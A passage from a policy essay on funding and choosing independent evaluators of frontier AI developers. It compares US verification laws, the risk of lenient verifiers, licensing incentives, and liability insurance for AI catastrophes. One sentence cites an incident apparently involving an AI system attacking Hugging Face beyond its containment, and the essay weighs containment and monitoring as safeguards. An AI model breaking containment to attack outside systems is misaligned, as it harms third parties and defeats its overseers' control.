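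Public bodies can also use private evaluators. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* says that this would spare the government from building costly testing facilities. But testing was voluntary, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute, so they could withhold bad ones.

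A government evaluator may also face pressure from its own government. CNBC reports that President Trump is unwilling to impede the industry's growth and has praised its executives for "tremendous self-policing". An official whose budget depends on such a government could be as reluctant to publish a harsh verdict as an evaluator who depends on a developer.

### Fees, donations, taxes and a common fund

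Company fees can pay for an evaluation immediately, as Anthropic's payment to Accenture shows, but they are unusually risky in this market because there are so few clients. An evaluator funded only by fees from five developers would get at least 20% of its revenue from one of them, which would exceed the 10% limit on revenue from one client that applies to American rating agencies.

Philanthropy avoids those fees, but Koivula and Tlaie called it unpredictable and insufficient in 2025. METR's $71 million suggests that donors can respond quickly to a crisis, but one well-known organisation's success doesn't guarantee money for others, or for METR once public attention fades. Taxes could provide steadier support if legislators protected the budget from yearly disputes, and they would suit tests that mainly benefit the public.

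Koivula and Tlaie's common fund would charge each of the top companies 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each company would contribute between $9.5 million (which they round to $10 million) and $50 million. They consider this similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

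If five companies spent $19 billion, $40 billion, $60 billion, $80 billion and $100 billion, the fund would collect about $150 million a year. At $500,000 per evaluator, including computing and other costs, that would pay for 300 people. This is within the range Stein and colleagues estimate for a public auditor, so the money looks adequate if enough qualified people exist.

The largest of the five companies would supply a third of the fund's budget. If membership were voluntary, that company could threaten to leave after a harsh report, and the fund's managers would know they could lose that money. A compulsory levy would prevent this. The levy should count rented computing as well as capital spending, because a developer that rents its data centres could train very large models with little capital spending of its own.

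Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. This might be the quickest way to start, but it would give the industry influence over who qualifies as an assessor, much as the boiler owners of Mannheim had influence over their engineer. Developers could reasonably advise on security requirements without voting on which assessors to admit.

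Besides controlling the money, the fund would have to require members to accept the assessor it chose and provide a standard level of access. Otherwise, a developer could refuse the assessor or allow only six days for the assessment. Koivula and Tlaie would also move assessors to a different company after a set period. But with so few experienced evaluators, the same handful of organisations might take turns, each knowing it would soon need the cooperation of a developer it had criticised.

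## Laws that create a market for AI verification

American laws and bills on AI verification from 2026 allow or require developers to hire private verifiers themselves. They leave out an important part of Koivula and Tlaie's common fund, which would choose the assessor as well as pay it. Some of the laws and bills also let a government decide who may act as a verifier, and call an approved verifier an independent verification organization (IVO).

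### Public targets and private methods

In the purest version of this design, a government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private verifiers. Each verifier develops its own test for that outcome, and developers choose among the verifiers. Suppose a government wants a model to refuse all but one in 10,000 requests for help with a biological weapon. One verifier might hire biologists to try to trick the model, and another might study a sample of real conversations. If both methods work, the verifier with the cheaper one should win more customers, and legislators don't have to amend a statute when someone finds a better method.

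In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, an approach they called "regulatory markets". (Clark then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.) Under Dean Ball's 2025 proposal, the purchase would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain protection from some lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

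The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) that opposes the design. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes companies opting in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity".

Supporters of these laws reasonably argue that legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. But New York's licensed emissions-testing garages formed something like a regulatory market, and competition seems to have made them more lenient. The garages all had to use the same test, whereas AI verifiers could also compete on their methods. That might produce better tests, but it would also give developers more ways to find an easy one.

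The design also needs an outcome that officials can measure. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have IVOs judge whether a developer has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remains. If a model has expected benefits of $50 billion but might cause a $1 trillion disaster, a verifier that puts the chance of disaster at 2% expects $20 billion of harm and passes the model, while one that puts it at 8% expects $80 billion and fails it. Both estimates could be honest, and a developer would have an obvious reason to hire the first verifier.

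Connecticut lets verifiers propose their own definitions of an acceptable level of risk. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), each applicant to a pilot programme must submit a definition with measurable targets and a way to check them. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five applicants, and its agreement with each one must set minimum standards for verification. If the department approves five different definitions, companies will be able to shop among standards as well as verifiers. The pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030, so researchers could at least compare the five. An earlier version of the bill assigned the evaluation to a university institute, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis (2026).

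### How California's bill lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 initially resembled Ball's proposal. In the version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a developer would have gained immunity from civil claims if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified its model. By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill offered only a presumption in court that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove.

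By January 2026, California's SB 813 proposed a state commission on AI standards. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. That summer, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee still described a commission that would write both minimum and advanced standards.

The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 included neither the commission nor the legal shield. LawAI's essay had already reported, incorrectly, that the bill had failed, though the shield did fail. The enacted text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a jury could hear that a developer passed an audit and still find the developer careless.

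This change helps people harmed by a system that a verifier wrongly approved, who would have lost their right to sue under the first version. It also makes an IVO's approval less valuable to a developer. A company that expected immunity to save it $100 million in claims might have paid $20 million for a certificate without caring how the verifier reached its decision. Now it has less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire an IVO at all, which the law doesn't require.

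The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for revoking that status. The factors it must consider include conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. It must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology, but their employers will be able to hire the IVOs whose standards the engineers help to shape.

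A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with California law must first register with the same agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) prints several versions of the bill. An earlier one would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client until 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only forbids them to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it is finished.

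### Who hires, pays and disciplines the verifier

Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state unique in this respect. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year.

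The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need an IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs.

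| Scheme | Who selects the verifier | Who pays | Ties it bars | Who sees the report | Who can discipline the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | The developer may, at market rates | Fees that depend on the result; dependence on the developer's management | No rule for individual assessments; the state gets yearly reports on methods and funding | The Government Operations Agency, by suspending or ending IVO status |
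| California AB 1405 | Normally the audited firm | The audited firm may, if the fee is reasonable | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; using the client's recent staff in some cases | The audited firm | The same agency, by removal from the register; the accountancy board handles accountants |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | A financial interest on either side; fees that depend on the result | The developer; the state and public get a redacted copy | The audit clause names nobody |
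| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer, according to LawAI | Typically the developer, according to LawAI | Each verifier proposes its own conflict policy | The state gets data and a yearly report from each verifier | The consumer protection department approves verifiers and sets terms with them |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | The developer | A financial interest on either side; fees that depend on the result | The developer; officials and the public get a redacted copy | The audit clause names nobody |
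| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer | Left to later regulations | The Under Secretary and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy | The Under Secretary, by revoking the licence |

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. If Congress passes it and the federal audits are at least as strict as Illinois's, Illinois could let developers comply with the federal rules instead of the state's.

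The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also leaves the choice to the developer. Companies that sign the voluntary code agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is understandable because the field is so small, but a company that offers little time and poor access may find that few evaluators want the job.

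### What a ban on result-based fees leaves in place

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer pay its compliance auditor, but the developer "shall not condition any payment, or the amount of any payment, on the results". Illinois and California have very similar rules. These rules would stop a developer from promising an auditor $5 million for a pass and $1 million for a fail.

The rule protects only the auditor's current payment, as does Underwriters Laboratories' practice of charging the same fee for a pass and a fail. It doesn't reduce q × V, the future business that an auditor can expect to lose by being honest. If the auditor expected $50 million from later work, and an honest fail raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, that fail still costs the auditor $15 million on average.

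The ban on financial interests has a similar gap. The auditor can't own shares in the developer, but it can earn most of its income from the developer's audit fees. American rating agencies at least have to limit how much of their revenue comes from one client.

The IVO provisions of the FRONTIER Act don't even ban result-based fees. They leave conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write. The regulations must require IVOs to report their funding sources and must ensure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". An IVO that depends on fees from AI companies might struggle to meet that requirement. The Under Secretary could read it strictly and cap the share of income that an IVO may take from one developer, or read it loosely and require only disclosure.

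Regulations could also make an IVO harder to dismiss, for example by requiring five-year contracts that a developer can't end early without the Under Secretary's consent. This would lower q for most of the contract, though the developer could still choose not to renew. If the government assigned the IVO, q would fall further. But the bill has the developer "retain" the IVO, so Congress would probably have to change the text.

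### Can the threat of losing a licence make up for it?

A licence gives the verifier something to lose (L). Suppose an IVO has three clients, each worth $50 million in future fees. If the government revokes its licence, it loses $150 million. Passing one bad developer saves it $15 million on average, so it does better by being honest if the chance of losing its licence over a false pass is above 10%.

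An IVO with one client has only $50 million to lose, so the chance would have to exceed 30%. With five clients, the threshold falls to 6%. Licensing therefore disciplines an IVO better when it has several clients, but there may be only about five developers to divide among the IVOs. If one IVO served nearly all of them, the government might hesitate to close it, because nobody else could take over its work. The collapse of Arthur Andersen left a similar problem in company auditing.

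The FRONTIER Act does more than the state laws to make revocation a real danger. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if they found that models it had verified did not achieve acceptable risk. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that had tested properly but missed the fault would still lose its licence.

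Somebody still has to discover that the model was too dangerous. Disasters are too rare to rely on for this, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. If a wrongly passed developer has a 1% chance each year of causing such an accident, the chance of at least one within five years is only about 5%, which is too low to keep even the IVO with three clients honest.

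A better way to raise p, the chance of discovery, is to use the Under Secretary's power to order another assessment to reproduce or validate the first. If the government rechecked a random quarter of all assessments, and each recheck had a 50% chance of exposing a false pass, the chance of discovery would be 12.5%. That would be enough for an IVO with three clients but not for one with a single client. The bill allows rechecks but doesn't require them, and the Under Secretary may have the developer obtain the second assessment. Rechecks would be a much stronger safeguard if the government chose who did them.

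Under the bill, an IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer can't hide a bad verdict and hire another IVO. It must also tell both within seven days if it learns that an earlier finding is no longer valid. The developer decides what to redact from the public version, but officials can challenge the redactions and ask for the full report. A developer can still shop around before hiring an IVO by trying to guess which one will be lenient.

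Lawsuits would add very little to L. The FRONTIER Act protects licensed IVOs from almost every claim over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. If a model destroyed $5 billion of property without hurting anyone, nobody could sue the IVO. Some protection may be justified, since a small nonprofit could never pay for a disaster and might refuse the work. But the bill also rules out claims limited to an amount the IVO could afford.

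The revocation rule might also make IVOs too cautious. An IVO can protect its licence by listing every weakness it can think of and recommending a remedy for each. If a report contains 200 recommendations, the developer and the Under Secretary may overlook the three that matter, though this would be a milder failure than a false pass.

Californian IVOs have less to lose. Hiring one is voluntary, and an auditor that loses its IVO status doesn't automatically lose its place on the AB 1405 register, so it might continue to sell other audits. Removal from the register would hurt the auditor more, but the agency first has to give it a chance to correct or contest the violation. Registration is also a weaker form of approval than a licence, because auditors must send the agency a description of their procedures, but the law doesn't require the agency to test whether those procedures work.

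Illinois relies mainly on auditors' reputations, because its audit clause doesn't provide for licensing auditors or inspecting their work. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher penalty is at most 0.6% of a large developer's annual revenue.

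Developers in Illinois may also restrict an auditor's note-taking and stop it from copying or keeping documents. This protects trade secrets but would leave fewer records for a later back-check. The FRONTIER Act allows similar restrictions on compliance auditors, but requires IVOs to keep the material supporting their reports for at least five years.

Latham & Watkins expect few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. If only three firms qualify and all are busy, a developer can't easily replace one, so q falls. But a state that needs all three to make its law work will be reluctant to discipline them.

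### The dispute over letting developers choose

LawAI objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives the verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. It would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The objection fits the evidence from garages and credit ratings. It applies less to the FRONTIER Act than to SB 813, because the FRONTIER Act makes revocation mandatory and requires each report to go straight to the government. But neither provision stops a developer from replacing its IVO.

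Supporters mostly argue that outside verification is better than self-assessment. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues for the FRONTIER Act on the ground that AI companies should not evaluate themselves, just as drug companies don't have the final say on their clinical trials and public companies don't write their own audit opinions. That is a good argument for having a verifier, but it doesn't answer LawAI's objection, because public companies still hire their own auditors, and Enron's auditor gave its accounts a clean opinion.

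Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* also stresses independence, meaning that the vendor isn't checking its own work. A handout on the Minnesota House of Representatives website goes further and describes IVOs as "fully independent from industry". An IVO could be independent in ownership and management, but if it needs a developer to renew its contract, it is not financially independent of that developer.

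*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, makes a stronger point about what verifiers should examine. It compares independent verification to a crash test of the product, as distinct from an audit of whether a company kept its word. The distinction exposes a weakness in the Illinois law, under which a developer could write an undemanding safety framework, follow it and receive a good audit. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would have to assess whether the framework was adequate, and would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

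The comparison with crash tests is less helpful for deciding who should pay. Car insurers fund some of the best-known American tests, and they lose money if a car is more dangerous than it looks. A carmaker that dislikes the results can't switch to a more lenient tester.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presents it as a flexible, voluntary framework that gives California the lead while Washington fails to act. According to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the state will require IVOs to be independent of the companies they assess. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported both SB 813 and AB 1405 while they were before the legislature, calling them complementary. They do complement each other, since SB 813 identifies the more expert auditors and AB 1405 sets basic rules for all auditors.

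A law that leaves verification voluntary might still help a new profession agree on methods, and a customer or another state could later require an approved verifier, as fire insurers once required UL's label. Until one of them does, the developers with the most to hide can decline to hire a verifier.

The FRONTIER Act would at least make Congress revisit IVOs' independence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would have to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence from the industry, and to recommend changes. If the first few reports showed that developers were replacing strict IVOs with lenient ones, Congress would have evidence for no longer letting developers choose their IVOs, though by then both developers and established IVOs would have a financial interest in keeping the system.

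## Insurance as a check on AI developers

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wrote LawAI's essay against letting developers choose their IVOs, wants liability insurers to do the checking. A developer would have to buy cover, and the insurer would assess the developer itself or hire specialists to do it. An insurer that cleared a dangerous developer would have to pay for at least some of the harm.

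Suppose weak security adds 3 percentage points to a developer's yearly chance of causing a $1 billion accident. An IVO that ignored the problem would risk its licence only if the government found out. An insurer that covers the full $1 billion can expect to pay an extra $30 million a year until the developer fixes the problem. The insurer has good reason to refuse cover or raise the premium by $30 million, and the higher premium gives the developer a reason to improve its security.

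Weil also thinks the government would need less expertise to oversee insurers than IVOs. He argues that if officials could judge models well enough to catch lenient IVOs, there would be little reason to use IVOs at all. With insurers, he says, officials would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and check that the insurers could pay. But whether an insurer has enough capital depends on how likely its customers are to cause an accident, so officials would still need some estimate of the risk from AI.

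Under Weil's plan, a yearly policy would cover everything a developer does, not just one model. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run or released a model for anyone to download and run. Premiums would depend on things an insurer can observe, such as the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deploys its models. A developer whose systems were hard to assess would pay more, which would give it a reason to let assessors see more.

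CSIS replies that IVOs would work under a public licence, and that an insurer relying on an IVO's verdict would still risk its own money. (Fathom, which promotes IVOs, paid for the CSIS paper.) The second point is good, but it works best if the insurer also chooses the IVO. Weil's proposal would allow this, since insurers could hire outside evaluators, and he thinks Congress could add it by amending the FRONTIER Act.

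The plan also depends on courts making developers pay for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian working group on AI that insurance probably won't work without liability. Victims now generally have to prove that a developer failed to take some well-established precaution, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. Under strict liability, they wouldn't have to prove carelessness. But Mark Geistfeld, in a paper summarised by LexBlog, warns that strict liability would greatly increase total insurance costs, because many victims already have their own cover, such as health insurance, and customers would pay for the developers' cover through higher prices. His objection seems weaker for bystanders, who don't buy the product.

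### What insurers sell now

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. In 2026 more than 60 American insurance groups filed to exclude AI from their policies, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because somebody suing it mentioned AI. Tech Policy Press reports that another insurer, Mosaic, explained that AI was too much of a "black box". But the approvals don't show how many customers have lost cover. AIG, for example, obtained the right to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

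Frontier developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Both have reportedly considered setting up captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. A captive can spread a company's costs over time, but it is hardly an independent check, because the parent controls it and ultimately bears its losses.

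A few specialist insurers do cover AI. Since 2018 Munich Re has sold policies that pay if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act, according to *The coverage gap*, but only if the customer can show it complies with the act's governance rules. Such cover rewards customers for preparing but also reduces what they lose if they are fined. Specialist policies usually pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

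The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, combines a standard, audits and insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers the safety and reliability of AI agents. AIUC insures businesses for up to $50 million, but only after they are certified. Outside evaluators check each business every quarter, and the business pays for the checks. If an evaluator finds that a business doesn't meet the standard, AIUC can refuse to insure it. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a policyholder in February 2026.

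It matters less here that the client pays the auditor, because an insurer also has to accept the result, as with Underwriters Laboratories' label. But the firm that sells a policy may not pay the claims. Armilla, another start-up, sells cover on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. A seller that earned mainly commission could gain from an easy standard, at least until those insurers noticed their losses.

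In Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, AIUC's founders and their colleague Cristian Trout argue that insurers want AI to be widely adopted and want to manage its risks carefully. They sell this insurance, and it is too new for its claims record to test their argument. Their biographies show ties to Anthropic and METR's board, which would matter if AIUC assessed a frontier developer.

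A July 2026 report by AIUC, with co-authors from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, claims that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that don't mention AI and for which insurers charged nothing extra. This is another claim that is convenient for a seller. If the claim is right, many businesses have more cover than they realise but could lose it at their next renewal.

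### Would insurers make AI safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to act like cyber insurers, who mostly set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry. These premiums can keep an insurer solvent, but a company that spends $10 million on safety may pay the same as a similar company that spends nothing.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain why better pricing would be difficult. Most insurers lack the technical experts to assess an AI system, and an insurer that demands a thorough assessment may lose the customer to a competitor that only sends a questionnaire. There is also little agreement about which safeguards work. Insurers may learn little even from claims, because when a hacker breaks into a company, the victim and its insurer may never find out whether an AI tool wrote the malicious code. Schwarcz and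 Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide and may happen often enough to provide good data.

They would rather have governments require companies to report incidents and carry out audits and tests. But they admit that regulators would face many of the same problems as insurers, so their argument is stronger against relying on insurance alone than against having insurance at all.

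LawAI also republished a reply, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Trout says he finished the research before joining AIUC. He argues that insurers can get data on AI more easily than they could on the first nuclear power stations, because they can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails. He also says that cyber insurers have improved and now scan their customers' systems continuously.

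Trout thinks even crude premiums would help, because a developer whose premium rises as it deploys its models more widely has a reason not to deploy them recklessly. This is plausible, but much of Schwarcz and Wolff's point still holds, because if two developers with the same number of users pay the same premium, the more careful one gets no reward for its care.

Trout's best evidence comes from the 1970s, when nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report estimated one in every 20,000 years. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' estimate means one incident every four years, and the government's means one every 200. Trout says only the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. This shows that insurers can judge a rare risk with very little data. However, a reactor can run for decades with much the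 same design, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, are more optimistic about the market. In May 2026 they argued that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies were already paying some AI claims and a dedicated market would develop. They may be right, but cyber insurance became a successful business without clearly making its customers safer.

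### Why catastrophes are different

Insurers can learn quickly about ordinary business losses. If a company's chatbot answers a million enquiries a month and makes a costly mistake in one of every 10,000, at an average of $800 each, the company loses about $80,000 a month. After three months an insurer will have seen about 300 mistakes, enough to set a reasonable premium and to notice if an update doubles the error rate. Some business losses are less regular, as Anthropic's copyright settlement shows.

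Catastrophes provide far less information. If five frontier developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be a 78% chance of no catastrophe in the next five years. If the yearly risk were 0.1% each, the chance would be 98%. An insurer could therefore learn little from five quiet years about which figure was right, although the fair premium is ten times higher in the first case. By then the developers would also have replaced their models several times.

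Another problem is that many businesses use the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $10 million, and each customer has a 1% chance of a full claim every year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. But if they all come from a fault in one shared model, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and owe $10 billion about once a century. The average cost is the same, but an insurer with $500 million in capital could survive the independent claims and would be bankrupted by the shared fault.

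Weil accepts that private insurers can't cover the very largest harms. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and he says an insurer facing a disaster that large would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore proposes that insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and that public officials oversee the risks that premiums don't reflect. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, to make a developer pay for the catastrophe it had risked. In 2024 Trout objected that this might be unconstitutional, and that juries would have to guess how close the disaster had been.

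Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and monitoring, would largely prevent catastrophes too. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face supports his argument, since stronger containment could have prevented it and might also prevent something much worse. But an insurer worried mostly about copyright claims might find it more cost-effective to require developers to license their training data, which would do nothing to contain a dangerous agent.

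Insurance may improve safety most when it covers rare disasters, which are the hardest risks to price. Trout reasons that competition and optimism lead companies to neglect these risks, whereas customers already punish companies for unreliable products. In the studies of pollution insurance he cites, cover for small, frequent spills sometimes made firms less careful and at best improved their behaviour slightly, while cover for catastrophic pollution, such as large oil spills, appeared to reduce harm. This is a reason to make insurers cover AI catastrophes, which most of them would rather exclude.

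### Who would pay for the largest losses

Insurers may not have enough capital to sell the cover that a government requires developers to buy. If Congress required $10 billion of cover, OpenAI would need about 33 times the amount it had reportedly found in 2025. Weil replies that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. That is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger. But if no insurer can sell enough cover at any price, the rule will stop safe developers as well as dangerous ones.

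*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that the government insure developers directly, through an AI Disaster Insurance Program. The government already bears much of the risk without charging for it, because after a disaster it could hardly refuse to help the victims or rescue a vital industry. Under the programme, any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power (adjusted for the efficiency of its software) would have to pay a fee for each training run.

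A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and a yearly survey of experts would supply the probabilities. For example, if the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, that disaster would add $100 million to the fee. The survey would include the developers, who know the most about their models but have a reason to understate the danger.

To encourage honesty, Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If 30% say the risk is high but the average prediction was 20%, those who said "high" earn a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so each respondent can expect to do best by answering honestly.

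This works only if respondents believe that most of the others are honest, so Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. He also suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. That would remove the developer's reason to understate the risk, but the developer might then exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Honest experts can also all make the same mistake.

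Trout criticised the fees nuclear operators paid for government cover. The fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator saved nothing by running the plant more carefully. His own proposed fee could have the same weakness if it depended only on computing power. The paper also mentions individual fees, which could reward a careful developer, but the experts would then need to know what precautions each company takes.

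Some of the money would fund safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they wanted, and the government would add more to projects with several supporters. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, but research that might embarrass all of them could get very little. Money spent on research would not be available to compensate victims, so taxpayers might have to pay for most of a disaster.

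Trout now prefers to start with a mutual owned by the developers. If they didn't form one, the government could require cover for catastrophes and push insurers into a joint pool. In his longer paper, he also proposes barring developers from meeting the requirement with captives. A proposal described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) might encourage developers to form a mutual by making each frontier developer liable for part of the damage when another causes a catastrophe. Many of the largest American law firms already insure one another through mutuals, even though they compete for clients.

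A mutual of five AI developers, like the mill owners' mutuals, would have good reason to inspect its members. It would have less reason to guard against harm to outsiders that exceeds what its members could be made to pay. It might also struggle to discipline its largest member.

AIUC's July 2026 report suggests dividing the cost, with private insurers paying roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund paying the next tens of billions and the government acting as a backstop for both. Insurers helped write the report and would benefit from a limit on their share. A limit that low would also give them less reason to inspect. In the earlier policy-limit example, an insurer that covered $500 million would save only $2.5 million a year from the $5 million inspection. The industry fund would have much more to lose, so it would make sense for the fund to choose the inspectors.

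A developer could also issue catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose the money if a defined disaster occurred. The money would already be set aside when victims needed it, whereas an insurer could fail before paying them. But a $1 billion bond would cover only 1% of a $100 billion disaster.
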